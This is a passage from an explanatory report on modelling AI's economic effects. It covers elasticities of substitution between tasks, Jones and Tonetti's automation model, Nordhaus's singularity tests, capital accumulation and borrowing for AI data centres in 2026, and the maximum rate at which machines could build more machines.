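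The extra research that a larger GDP pays for has little effect by 2030, because new ideas take decades to accumulate. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent above its no-AI path in 2030. Those ideas do not improve AI, so a user who expects AI to speed up its own development has to allow for that by choosing a higher gain per task. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that lets readers run the model, acknowledges that more than one reviewer thought the paper underestimated AI's effect on technological progress.

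Other omissions could make the projected gains too high. The model assumes that customers buy whatever the economy can produce, so job losses never reduce spending, which would cause further job losses. It also leaves out recessions, policy responses and political opposition to data centres. Nolan reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. Moll argues that such growth would require automation to spread faster than it ever has and people to keep spending on the things that AI makes cheap. Some reviewers of the model regarded its extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought its modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

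## Setting how far unautomated tasks limit output

Multiplying reach, use and gain works well when AI's effects are small. When AI makes some tasks almost free, the tasks that still need people limit output, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks determines how much.

### The ceiling on output

Suppose that all work consists of many tasks of equal weight, and that x_i is the amount of task i that people or AI perform. Economists often combine the tasks into one quantity, the labour composite N:

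N = (average of x_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ corresponds to an elasticity of 1/(1 − ρ). If people begin by performing one unit of every task, N equals 1. Now let AI multiply the supply of a fraction f of the tasks by M, while people do the same amount of the others as before:

N = (f × M^ρ + 1 − f)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is below zero, M^ρ shrinks towards zero as M grows. (With ρ = −1, it is simply 1/M.) Unlimited AI labour therefore removes the first term and leaves a ceiling:

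N = (1 − f)^(1/ρ)

The table gives the ceiling for several values of ρ, as a multiple of the starting level.

| ρ | Elasticity | N, f = 1/3 | N, f = 1/3, displaced workers move | GDP, f = 1/3, capital fixed | N, f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.08 | 1.63 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| −2.33 | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.28 | 10 |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 1.87 | 2.80 | 1.45 | 35 |
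| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 1.63 | 100 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 7.59 | 11.4 | 3.38 | 100,000 |

With a low elasticity, output nears its ceiling quickly as AI labour grows. At ρ = −1 and f = 1/3, ten times as much AI labour raises N to 1.43, and further increases can never raise it above 1.5. Cheaper computing then adds almost nothing unless it also widens the range of tasks AI can do. At ρ = −0.2, where the elasticity is higher, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises N only to 4.2, so the ceiling of 7.6 hardly matters for a projection of a few years.

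This happens because spending shifts away from the tasks that AI performs, which also makes Hulten's theorem inaccurate for large changes. In the ρ = −1 example, those tasks' share of spending falls from a third to under 5 percent when their supply grows tenfold. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who pointed out that slowly improving industries tend to absorb a growing share of spending and can slow the whole economy.

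If the stock of buildings, vehicles and other equipment stays fixed, GDP rises by less than N because the same equipment must support more work. With a Cobb–Douglas production function and a capital weight of 0.4, GDP is proportional to N^0.6, so a 2.25-fold rise in N raises GDP by 63 percent. This may overstate the gain, since the Cobb–Douglas function sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and work at one. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same rise in N would raise GDP by 50 percent, and no rise in N could raise it by more than 150 percent. If investors instead expand capital in line with output, GDP eventually rises by the same factor as N.

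The ceiling also assumes that people who lose their tasks to AI don't take up other ones. If they spread evenly over the remaining tasks, and are as good at them as the people already doing them, N rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − f). This factor is 1.5 when f is a third and 10 when f is 90 percent. Holding human labour fixed therefore suits a projection of a few years better than one of several decades.

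### What free software would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same formula to the whole economy. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP and its output becomes unlimited, GDP rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Unlimited software would therefore add about 2 percent to GDP with an elasticity of 0.5, and 0.9 percent with 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

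They also consider cognitive work, which they assume is a third of GDP. Making it unlimited raises GDP by 19 percent with an elasticity of 0.3, by 50 percent with 0.5, and more than threefold with 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports a 19 percent gain, citing Jones's more recent essay, but in that case AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if the elasticity is 0.2.

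AI could add more than these figures indicate. The calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they and the equipment they used moved to other tasks without any loss of productivity, the 19 percent gain would become 78 percent. The calculation also fixes the set of tasks that software performs, so the 2 percent is only the value of having more of what software already does. The main attraction of very cheap software is that it could take over tasks that people do now.

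### How past automation raised productivity

Jones and Tonetti studied the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, as well as five industries, to find out how quickly the set of automated tasks has grown. In their model, a machine can perfectly replace a worker at a given task, and a firm switches to the machine once it is cheaper. The two cost the same at that point, so the firm saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people.

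National accounts don't record which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used an OpenAI research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each was at different dates. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, an average of 1.7 percent of the tasks still done by people became automated.

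Jones and Tonetti then divide productivity growth into two parts:

growth of total factor productivity = baseline + capital share × gap

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any general improvement. The gap is how much faster machines improve than people. The productivity of labour, adjusted for its share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. But automation also concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4 points of growth by itself. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so the gap must have been about 3.6 points a year. In the computer industry it was 9.5 points. (Strictly, the method gives a maximum for the baseline and a minimum for the gap, and it assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.)

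Better machines raised living standards mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of productivity growth since then would not have happened. Spending would have shifted away from automated tasks, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero.

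This history depends heavily on the language model's estimates. If the true automation rate was half the estimate, the gap in private business falls from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1, and the baseline could explain nearly all growth. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. Changing the elasticity matters less, since values from 0.1 to 0.5 give a minimum gap of 2.2 to 6.2 points.

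### Two simulated futures

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Higher output funds more research, new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. One simulation continues the historical pace of automation in private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, a case Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere" in slides from May 2026. The table uses the slides' results, which are newer than the March draft's.

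| | Historical pace | Moore's Law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Later growth | 3.0% in the second half of the century | 7.3% in 2030, 13.0% in 2040 |
| Income per person, relative to a steady 2% trend | 1.04 times in 2040, 1.15 times in 2060, 1.38 times in 2080 | 1.5 times in 2030, 3.2 times in 2040, 23.5 times in 2050 |

At the historical pace, the gain by 2060 is modest, although the estimate has changed from 19 to 13 to 15 percent across successive drafts. Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth if machines improve fast enough everywhere. With Moore's Law everywhere, the incomes in the table imply that growth averages more than 20 percent a year in the 2040s and passes 30 percent before 2050. Even the March draft, which had slower growth, projected infinite income before 2060.

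The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent, but the US economy did not grow that fast in the early 2020s. The simulation is therefore more useful for estimating how long the process takes once it begins than for predicting when it will happen. If machines everywhere started to improve at the computer industry's rate in 2026, growth would reach 13 percent around 2046.

Each simulation has three versions, which differ in whether people remain necessary. In one, 3 percent of tasks always need a person, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In another, machines take over every task by some date and growth explodes. The baseline lies between these, with the share of tasks done by people shrinking towards zero but never reaching it. At the historical pace, the three paths are almost identical for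 75 years, so a modeller projecting to 2050 doesn't need to know whether a few tasks will always need people.

Whether growth explodes in the baseline depends on the strength of the feedback through research. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number Φ, and growth keeps accelerating if Φ is above 1. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ))/g

where h is the rate at which people improve (0.5 percent a year), x is the automation rate (1.7 percent) and g is the growth of output (3 percent). With an elasticity of 0.3, Φ is 0.98, just below the threshold. An elasticity of 0.32 would bring it to 1, and 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, would bring it to 1.3. The available evidence can't distinguish 0.30 from 0.32, so the model can't settle whether growth at the historical pace would eventually explode. Its finding that the next few decades would bring only slow acceleration does not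 depend on the answer.

### The dispute over the pace of automation

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model contains nothing specific to AI. He thinks it explains past growth reasonably well but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to differ from earlier machines. He objects that ideas in the model improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas businesses have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold them back.

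This objection has some theoretical support. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia analyse an economy in which machines improve as they gather data. When tasks are complements, investors move capital towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. Jones and Tonetti can reply that businesses had the same incentive in the past, so the historical automation rate already includes its effects. The objection is stronger if AI makes it much easier than before to direct research at a chosen task.

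Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that investors can accumulate. The model already lets capital replace a worker completely at any task, so this would change less than it appears to. A digital worker is then a very productive kind of capital, and the question is still how soon it can do the remaining tasks. Another of his suggestions, that people and AI may perform the hardest tasks together, would change the model more. Better AI would then make workers more productive at those tasks, which the model rules out. Jones and Tonetti partly avoid the problem by splitting jointly performed tasks into subtasks, but this works only if people and machines do separate parts of the work.

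The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case, because it expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade. The elasticity would then stop mattering, since the ceiling formula, (1 − f)^(1/ρ), grows without limit as f approaches one for any negative ρ.

The prediction requires automation to proceed much faster than it has in the past. If people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023 and machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the historical rate, that share would take 132 years to fall to 2 percent. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, it would take 54 years. To reach 2 percent by 2035, machines would have to take over more than 19 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, about eleven times the historical rate.

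Bayesian Investor's evidence for such a break is that AI systems now learn skills that transfer between tasks, and that the evaluator METR has measured rapid growth in the length of the tasks they can complete. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they could hardly show the effect. But the evidence mostly concerns cognitive work, and applying it to nursing or rewiring an old house requires a further assumption. Jones's counterexample is self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since driverless vehicles completed a desert race in 2005.

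Even if robots arrive on time, other inputs could become scarce. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030. Jones and Tonetti's model omits energy and land, so its fastest simulation may overstate growth in an economy where machines do nearly everything.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, notes that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014 without any lasting acceleration in economic growth. He argues that the effect of cheaper computing depends on how easily it can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above one, production shifts towards computing and growth rises, but if it is below one, further improvements in computing eventually have no effect on growth.

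Growth depends on substitution by consumers as well as producers. Suppose people buy only information, which improves quickly, and handicrafts, which improve slowly. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below one, handicrafts take up a growing share of household spending, and consumption growth slows to the pace of handicrafts. If it is above one, spending shifts to information and consumption growth approaches the pace of that sector. Growth without an upper bound still requires easy substitution in production.

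Nordhaus tested the consumer side with US data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012. In general, spending rose fastest in the categories whose prices rose fastest. Buyers did not switch to cheaper products enough to increase those products' share of spending, so the elasticity was below one and the Baumol effect was slowing growth.

For production, he worked out what the data should show if an explosion were approaching:

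| If an explosion is approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising by about half a point a year |
| Capital goods become much cheaper | Prices fell slowly, except for computers |
| Capital grows faster than output | It was growing slightly more slowly |
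| Computers and software dominate the capital stock | Their share was rising, but would take over a century to do so |

Nordhaus concluded that an explosion was not near. His tests on productivity and wages are good evidence that none had begun by the mid-2010s, but his test on capital's share is weaker than it looks. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation by Nordhaus in which growth does accelerate, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive each year. With those values, the standard formula for income shares makes the ratio of capital's income to labour's rise by 2 percent a year, plus a fifth of the growth rate of capital per worker. A capital share of 40 percent would therefore rise by only about half a percentage point a year at first, which is roughly what Nordhaus observed. Extending that trend forward would miss the later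 acceleration.

### The falling income share of computers

Jones and Tonetti also test how easily computing can replace other inputs by looking at computers' share of income. If computing could easily replace them, falling prices would lead firms to buy so much more of it that this share would rise. In US private business, the share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Firms bought far more computing power, but not enough to make up for the fall in its price. An elasticity of substitution below one predicts this result, which is probably the most relevant historical evidence for judging projections based on cheaper computing.

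However, the series comes from data published in 2024, so it hardly covers the recent construction of AI data centres. If spending on AI chips keeps rising by roughly two thirds a year, as Epoch AI's figures imply, the share should start rising. Only a rise lasting several years would be evidence against a low elasticity, because the rise of the late 1990s reversed completely. Investors may also be buying chips expecting income that never arrives.

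### Choosing an elasticity

Most direct estimates measure the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour by looking at how much more machinery per worker firms use when wages rise relative to the rental price of machines. Machines often improve at the same time, which can also change how many machines firms want, so researchers have to separate the two effects.

Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies, with a preferred average of 0.3, and two other papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines when wages rise. The elasticity between tasks excludes that effect, so it should be lower, which is why Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3. Bayesian Investor attributes a value of 0.2 to a later version. Putting an estimate of the elasticity between capital and labour directly into a model that already represents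 automation separately would count the switch to machines twice.

The estimated elasticity of substitution also depends on the level of aggregation. A restaurant may find it hard to replace cooks with equipment, but customers can switch to factory-made meals. If the elasticity within firms is 0.4, the elasticity of demand between products is 3, and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the elasticity for the whole economy is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.66. Dividing work into finer tasks can raise or lower the elasticity. Writing a contract and checking it are strong complements, while two kinds of routine translation may be nearly interchangeable. The elasticity used in a model should therefore match the size of the model's tasks.

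Historical estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and automation capital may not apply to AI, because they describe machines that could do only some tasks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that treating automation capital as a perfect substitute for labour requires an elasticity far above existing estimates. This is a good reason to reject perfect substitution today, but it doesn't rule it out for future AI. The paper also points out that in task-based models, this elasticity depends on the share of automated tasks. If AI can do many more tasks, the measured elasticity should rise even if the tasks are no easier to substitute for one another. Aghion, Jones and Jones made a similar point earlier, that bottlenecks restrain growth but fully automating production and research can still make it explode.

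A sensitivity test can use elasticities between tasks of about 0.2 to 0.7, which cover the estimates above. To double the labour composite with human work on the other tasks unchanged, unlimited AI labour would have to cover 94 percent of tasks at an elasticity of 0.2, 80 percent at 0.3, 50 percent at 0.5 and 26 percent at 0.7. Modellers should vary the elasticity and the automation share together, because the effect of each depends on the other. *GATE* argues that bottlenecks matter less than many economists expect. Research has its own bottlenecks and may need a different elasticity. Short-term projections generally need a lower elasticity than long-term ones, because customers and firms take years to adjust to what has become cheaper.

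## Setting how strongly capital multiplies the gains

AI raises GDP by much more when the stock of equipment grows in line with output than when it stays fixed. A modeller therefore has to decide how much capital the economy will add, and how soon. The answer depends on capital's weight in output, how easily the economy can produce more capital, and whether companies can borrow to pay for it.

### Capital's weight in output

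In the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = A K^α L^(1−α), the yearly return on a unit of capital is αY/K. A rise in productivity, A, raises that return, so investors add capital until the return falls back to the level they require. Capital is then the same multiple of output as before. Writing K = kY and solving for output gives

Y = A^(1/(1−α)) × k^(α/(1−α)) × L

With k and L unchanged, a 10 percent rise in A multiplies output by 1.10^(1/(1−α)). The long-run gain is 13 percent if α is 0.2, 16 percent if it is 0.35 and 21 percent if it is 0.5.

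If machines take over a fraction f of human work, weighted by wages, the income from that work goes to the machines' owners, and capital's weight rises from α to α + f(1 − α). The table starts from α = 0.35 and shows the effect of a further 10 percent rise in productivity after this automation.

| Human work automated (f) | Capital's weight | Multiplier | Gain after ten years | Long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
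| 0% | 0.35 | 1.5 | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 0.51 | 2.1 | 13% | 22% |
| 50% | 0.68 | 3.1 | 15% | 34% |
| 75% | 0.84 | 6.2 | 16% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.94 | 15 | 17% | 333% |

The ten-year column assumes a constant saving rate, 5 percent depreciation and trend growth of 2 percent. Under those assumptions, the multiplier has little effect within a decade, because the extra capital has to be saved out of each year's output. A large multiplier also takes longer than a small one to have its full effect. Applying the long-run figure to a ten-year projection would therefore seriously overstate the gains, unless saving rises a lot or capital comes from abroad.

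The formula for capital's weight also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. The formula works well over a few years. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI automates 27 percent of work, so the formula gives a weight of 0.40 + 0.27 × 0.60 = 0.56, close to the model's capital share of 0.55. Over decades, the formula can be far off. It would have raised capital's share in US private business from 0.35 to about 0.8, given the automation that Jones and Tonetti estimate since 1950. The actual share averaged 0.35 because spending moved away from the automated tasks.

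If capital's weight does reach one, output is simply proportional to capital. With B for output per unit of capital, s for the share of output invested and δ for depreciation, growth is

g = sB − δ

Growth can then continue through capital accumulation without better technology, but it may be slow. At the capital stock Korinek and colleagues assume, 3.5 times yearly output, B is 0.29, and investing a quarter of output gives growth of only 2 percent a year. If a unit of capital produced output worth its own cost in a year (B = 1), the same investment would give 20 percent growth.

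Trammell and Korinek describe this number as how many machines one machine can build in a year. If it keeps rising, growth accelerates, and under the usual assumptions about households, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent this. In another of their examples, land and other fixed resources keep a weight of 5 percent, while automation raises capital's weight from 33 to 95 percent. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year then supports output growth of 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent.

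Consumption can grow more slowly than the stock of machines, even if the machines can copy themselves. If producing consumer goods still requires workers and capital has a weight of 0.35, a machine stock that grows by 20 percent a year raises consumption by only about 7 percent a year.

### How easily the economy can add capital

Korinek and colleagues reran two of their scenarios with capital supply elasticities other than the 3 used in their main results. Except for the net return, the figures below are percentage differences from the no-AI path in 2030.

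| | Elasticity 1 | 3 | 6 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP | 6.4 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Substantial: capital stock | 9.3 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 18.2 |
| Substantial: average wage | −1.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Substantial: net return, % a year | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Extreme: GDP | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Extreme: capital stock | 33.5 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 82.2 |
| Extreme: average wage | −9.2 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 30.1 |
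| Extreme: net return, % a year | 10.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

A higher elasticity doubles the GDP gain in the extreme scenario but has less effect in the substantial one. Changes at low values matter most, since raising the elasticity from 1 to 3 adds as much to GDP as raising it from 3 to infinity.

The average wage even changes sign. When a firm automates $100 of work with a log gain of 0.45, it saves $36 but has to rent $64 worth of capital. If capital is scarce, firms bid up its price, and everyone who uses machines pays more. Workers and owners of capital share the productivity gain according to

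0.6 × wage change + 0.4 × change in capital's rental price ≈ productivity gain

The productivity gain in the substantial scenario is about 3 percent. If the price of capital does not change, workers receive the whole gain, and wages rise by 5 to 6 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the rental price of capital, which covers depreciation as well as the net return, rises from 11.5 to 12.6 percent of capital's value, or 9 percent in log terms. Multiplying that rise by capital's share of income, 0.4, gives 3.6 percent, which is more than the whole productivity gain, so wages have to fall.

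If displaced workers find new jobs at once, the paper's exact equations leave the average wage unchanged at an elasticity of about 1.7 in the substantial scenario and 2.1 in the extreme one. Both values are uncomfortably close to 3. Workers do worse if AI replaces many people but saves little on each task. In one such case, with an elasticity of 1, Korinek and colleagues find that GDP rises by 7.2 percent while labour income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income on its no-AI path would then take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

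Korinek and colleagues chose 3 as a compromise. Earlier work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo implies a value of about 6, but the economy in their model takes decades to adjust, and they note that much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that automated office work mostly needs computing, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two.

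A rough check suggests that a value of 3 is too high for a projection ending in 2030. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent above its no-AI path. Since capital is 3.5 times yearly output, the extra machines, buildings and chips are worth 48 percent of a year's GDP. Adding them between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would take about 14 percent of GDP each year, on top of ordinary investment. By comparison, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the worldwide investment of the five largest builders of AI infrastructure at 2.4 percent of US GDP in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027.

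Even an elasticity of 1 would require spending about 9 percent of GDP a year. Falling chip prices would reduce that spending, but the model doesn't include this effect because it has only one kind of capital. Still, a sensitivity test for 2030 should include an elasticity of 1 and probably some lower values.

### Adjustment costs and construction delays

A single elasticity does not distinguish adjustment costs, which make fast expansion expensive, from construction delays, which prevent capital from arriving before a certain date at any price.

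Economists usually assume that the total cost of investing an amount I, starting from a capital stock K, is

I + (φ/2) × (I/K)² × K

The last dollar's worth of capital then costs 1 + φ × I/K dollars, where I/K is the year's investment divided by the existing capital stock. If φ is 1, a company that replaces a quarter of its equipment in a year pays $1.25 for the last dollar's worth, while a company that also doubles its stock pays $2.25. Companies therefore spread their investment over time.

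This formula does not fit the AI boom. It predicts that investment jumps after a single improvement in technology and then slows. But according to Wachter and Wachter, investment by the five firms rose by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025, and the firms' forecasts imply a rise of 98 percent in 2026. From 2029 onwards, the paper replaces the formula with a rule that firms close a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. At that rate, they close 70 percent of a gap in three years and 87 percent in five. If they closed only a fifth each year, they would be about halfway after three years, so the speed is worth varying in any projection that ends around 2030.

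Construction delays matter most when demand rises late. In the extreme scenario, companies that need two years to build a chip factory or data centre for 2030 would have to start when demand was less than a fifth of its 2030 level, so investors would need to be either very confident that demand would grow or lucky.

Some delays that more money would not have solved are already visible. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

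Electricity may be harder to add than chips. In Wachter and Wachter's mildest scenario, the AI sector's computing eventually draws 141 gigawatts, assuming a cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt. Running continuously, it would use about 1,240 terawatt-hours a year, three times what US AI data centres use in 2030 in Kim and colleagues' energy model. But Wachter and Wachter also cite an estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt, and at that price the same investment would buy only 44 gigawatts. Modellers who convert investment into electricity demand should therefore also vary the cost per gigawatt.

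### Investment and borrowing in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their planned investment for the whole year at $720–740 billion. This investment now exceeds the cash that their businesses generate, and FactSet (2026) describes a shift towards debt, new shares and leases to fund it.

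No single source gives the share of investment that debt pays for, but it can be roughly estimated. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) puts the four companies' borrowing since 2024 at around $500 billion. They invested about $1.1 trillion from the start of 2024 to September 2026, so borrowing equals about 45 percent of investment. Some of the borrowed money may have gone to other uses, such as repaying older debt.

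A forecast by the bank MUFG (2025) gives a similar share for data centres worldwide. It expects companies' own cash to cover $1.4 trillion of a $2.9 trillion total between 2025 and 2028, and debt to cover $1.15 trillion, or 40 percent. But the mix of debt has already changed. MUFG expected only $200 billion of ordinary corporate debt over the four years, while the largest technology companies issued over $100 billion of bonds in 2025 alone, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

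EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also reports a broader Federal Reserve measure, which exceeds $680 billion. Dividing either figure by the investment of four companies would exaggerate the debt share, because AI-related debt includes borrowing by others, such as chip companies. Debt alone can also understate the companies' commitments. PIMCO (2026), an investment firm, counts $822 billion in future lease payments, which the companies will owe even if demand disappoints.

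Borrowing mainly changes the timing of investment. Suppose a company wants $300 billion of data centres and has $100 billion a year to spend. Using only its own cash, it needs three years to build them. If it borrows $200 billion, it can build them all in the first year, so each data centre opens a year earlier on average. The company then spends the next two years' cash repaying the loan, and its investment stops unless it borrows again. Debt can bring a projected gain forward, but it should not raise the long-run level of output by itself. A modeller who extrapolates growth in spending during a borrowing boom would miss the slowdown that follows.

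Higher interest rates would slow the boom, though they affect AI less than most other investment. Chips wear out or become obsolete so quickly that interest is a small part of their yearly cost. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI capital has to earn 40 percent a year, including 25 points to replace worn-out equipment, while other capital needs only 12 percent. Under the paper's formula for desired capital, a one-point rise in required returns would cut AI capital by about 4 percent and other capital by 11 percent.

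Higher required returns could affect GDP a great deal, because other industries produce about 97 percent of output. If required returns rose by one percentage point, those industries' output would eventually fall by about 4 percent. Wachter and Wachter hold that output fixed when they calculate AI's effect on GDP. In their mildest scenario, though, required returns rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, which would lower other industries' output by a little under 1 percent.

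Lenders have become warier in 2026, but they are still lending. The Straits Times reports that investors want higher returns from the technology companies and that AI borrowing is pushing up interest rates on US government debt. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Joseph Brusuelas, who finds that demand for corporate and government debt remains strong but does not expect this to last. Brill (2026), a bond investor, writes in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine its pace. Shareholders can also restrain investment. In October, Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* that Amazon's share price fell even though its cloud business grew.

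Investment could fall sharply even if AI delivers what investors expect. In Wachter and Wachter's mildest scenario, the technology works, but no further breakthroughs follow. Once firms have the capital they want, they only need to replace it, and yearly investment falls from an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion. The drop equals about 2 percent of US GDP, although foreign suppliers would bear part of it. If revenue also disappoints, companies still owe interest and lease payments and have less cash for new equipment.

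### What current investment implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter also use the investment boom as evidence about AI's effect on productivity. Profit-seeking companies would invest this much only if they expected large productivity gains, and a short calculation gives the size of those gains.

The five firms invested $155 billion in 2022. If that just replaced the quarter of their equipment that wears out each year, they owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027, actual and expected investment adds up to $2,452 billion. In the model, desired capital rises in proportion to productivity, so the implied jump is

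(2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 = 2.7

The 0.75 and 1.75 account for wear over the four years. Output in the AI sector rises 1.93-fold when the productivity improvement arrives and another 1.39-fold as capital catches up. The combined rise is about 2.7-fold, which matches the long-run multiplier with α = 1/3, since 1.93^(1/(1−1/3)) ≈ 2.7.

The AI sector starts at 3.1 percent of the economy, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. This lies between the modest and substantial scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. One more jump raises the GDP gain to 20 percent and two raise it to 58 percent. Only the 5 percent gain is inferred from current investment, since the larger gains depend on the assumed further jumps.

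That figure is less sensitive to the spending assumptions than it looks. No company has published a plan for 2027, but if spending that year only matched 2026, the productivity jump would be 2.4-fold and the GDP gain about 4 percent. The $155 billion for 2022 also includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. If only half of it was for AI and the other half stayed constant, the productivity jump would rise to 4.4-fold, but the GDP gain would still be about 5 percent because the AI sector would start at half the size.

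The larger uncertainty is whether the companies are right. Wachter and Wachter point to the surplus of fibre-optic cable that telecommunications companies laid in the late 1990s. They also note that several companies may be building for the same customers, each expecting to win. When calculated separately for each company, the implied productivity jump ranges from 2-fold for Amazon to 6-fold for Oracle, and it is hard to see why the same technology would help one company three times as much as another. The estimate is best used as a measure of how large a productivity jump investors need.

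### How fast machines could build more machines

Suppose that AI and robots can do all work and that investors will pay for any amount of capital. Growth then depends on how quickly machines, factories and power stations can produce more of themselves. The limit is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. In an economy with a single product, it is

g = (1 − a)/k − δ

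where a is the amount of its own output that the economy uses up as materials for each unit it makes, k is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, and δ is depreciation. If a is 0.5, k is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the economy can grow at a continuous rate of 61 percent a year when it reinvests everything.

Government tables of what each industry buys from the others allow the same calculation for 398 US industries. The version below assumes current production methods, robots that cost $30,000 each, and plants that run as they would in a national emergency or around the clock. It doubles the capital that mining needs, to allow for poorer ores, and uses average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

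| | Emergency hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth rate, all output reinvested | 59% | 95% |
| Doubling time | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Continuous growth rate, with some consumption | 32% | 57% |
| Doubling time | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

All these rates are explosive, even with no improvement in technology beyond the automation itself. They are far above the 2 percent calculated earlier from g = sB − δ. Reinvesting all output instead of a quarter of it would raise that 2 percent to 24 percent. Much of the remaining difference comes from shifting production toward machinery, metals and the other industries required to build more machines, and from running plants for longer.

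The present economy produces mostly services and consumer goods, and shifting it towards heavy industry would take several years. The result also fails if people remain necessary for even a small share of essential work, because growth from accumulating capital alone would then eventually stop.

Critics also object that averages hide slow industries, most obviously chipmaking. An economy that doubles every 1.2 years would more than triple in the two years or so it takes a new chip factory to start production. Defenders of the estimate reply that chips are a small part of the capital stock and that companies could build extra factories in advance. Their reply is plausible once growth is steady, but it doesn't explain how the industry would get through the first few doublings, when nobody knows how many factories to build.

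Fuel could become scarce too. Building four times today's capital stock with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to electricity avoids this, but a grid that relies on solar power and batteries needs more capital than the present one, so it lowers the maximum growth rate.

Demand for so much output, which some critics doubt would exist, could come from companies competing for markets or governments competing for military power. They could keep ordering more factories even if consumers did not buy the extra output. GDP could then grow explosively while household consumption rose much more slowly.

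## Deciding whether AI speeds up its own improvement

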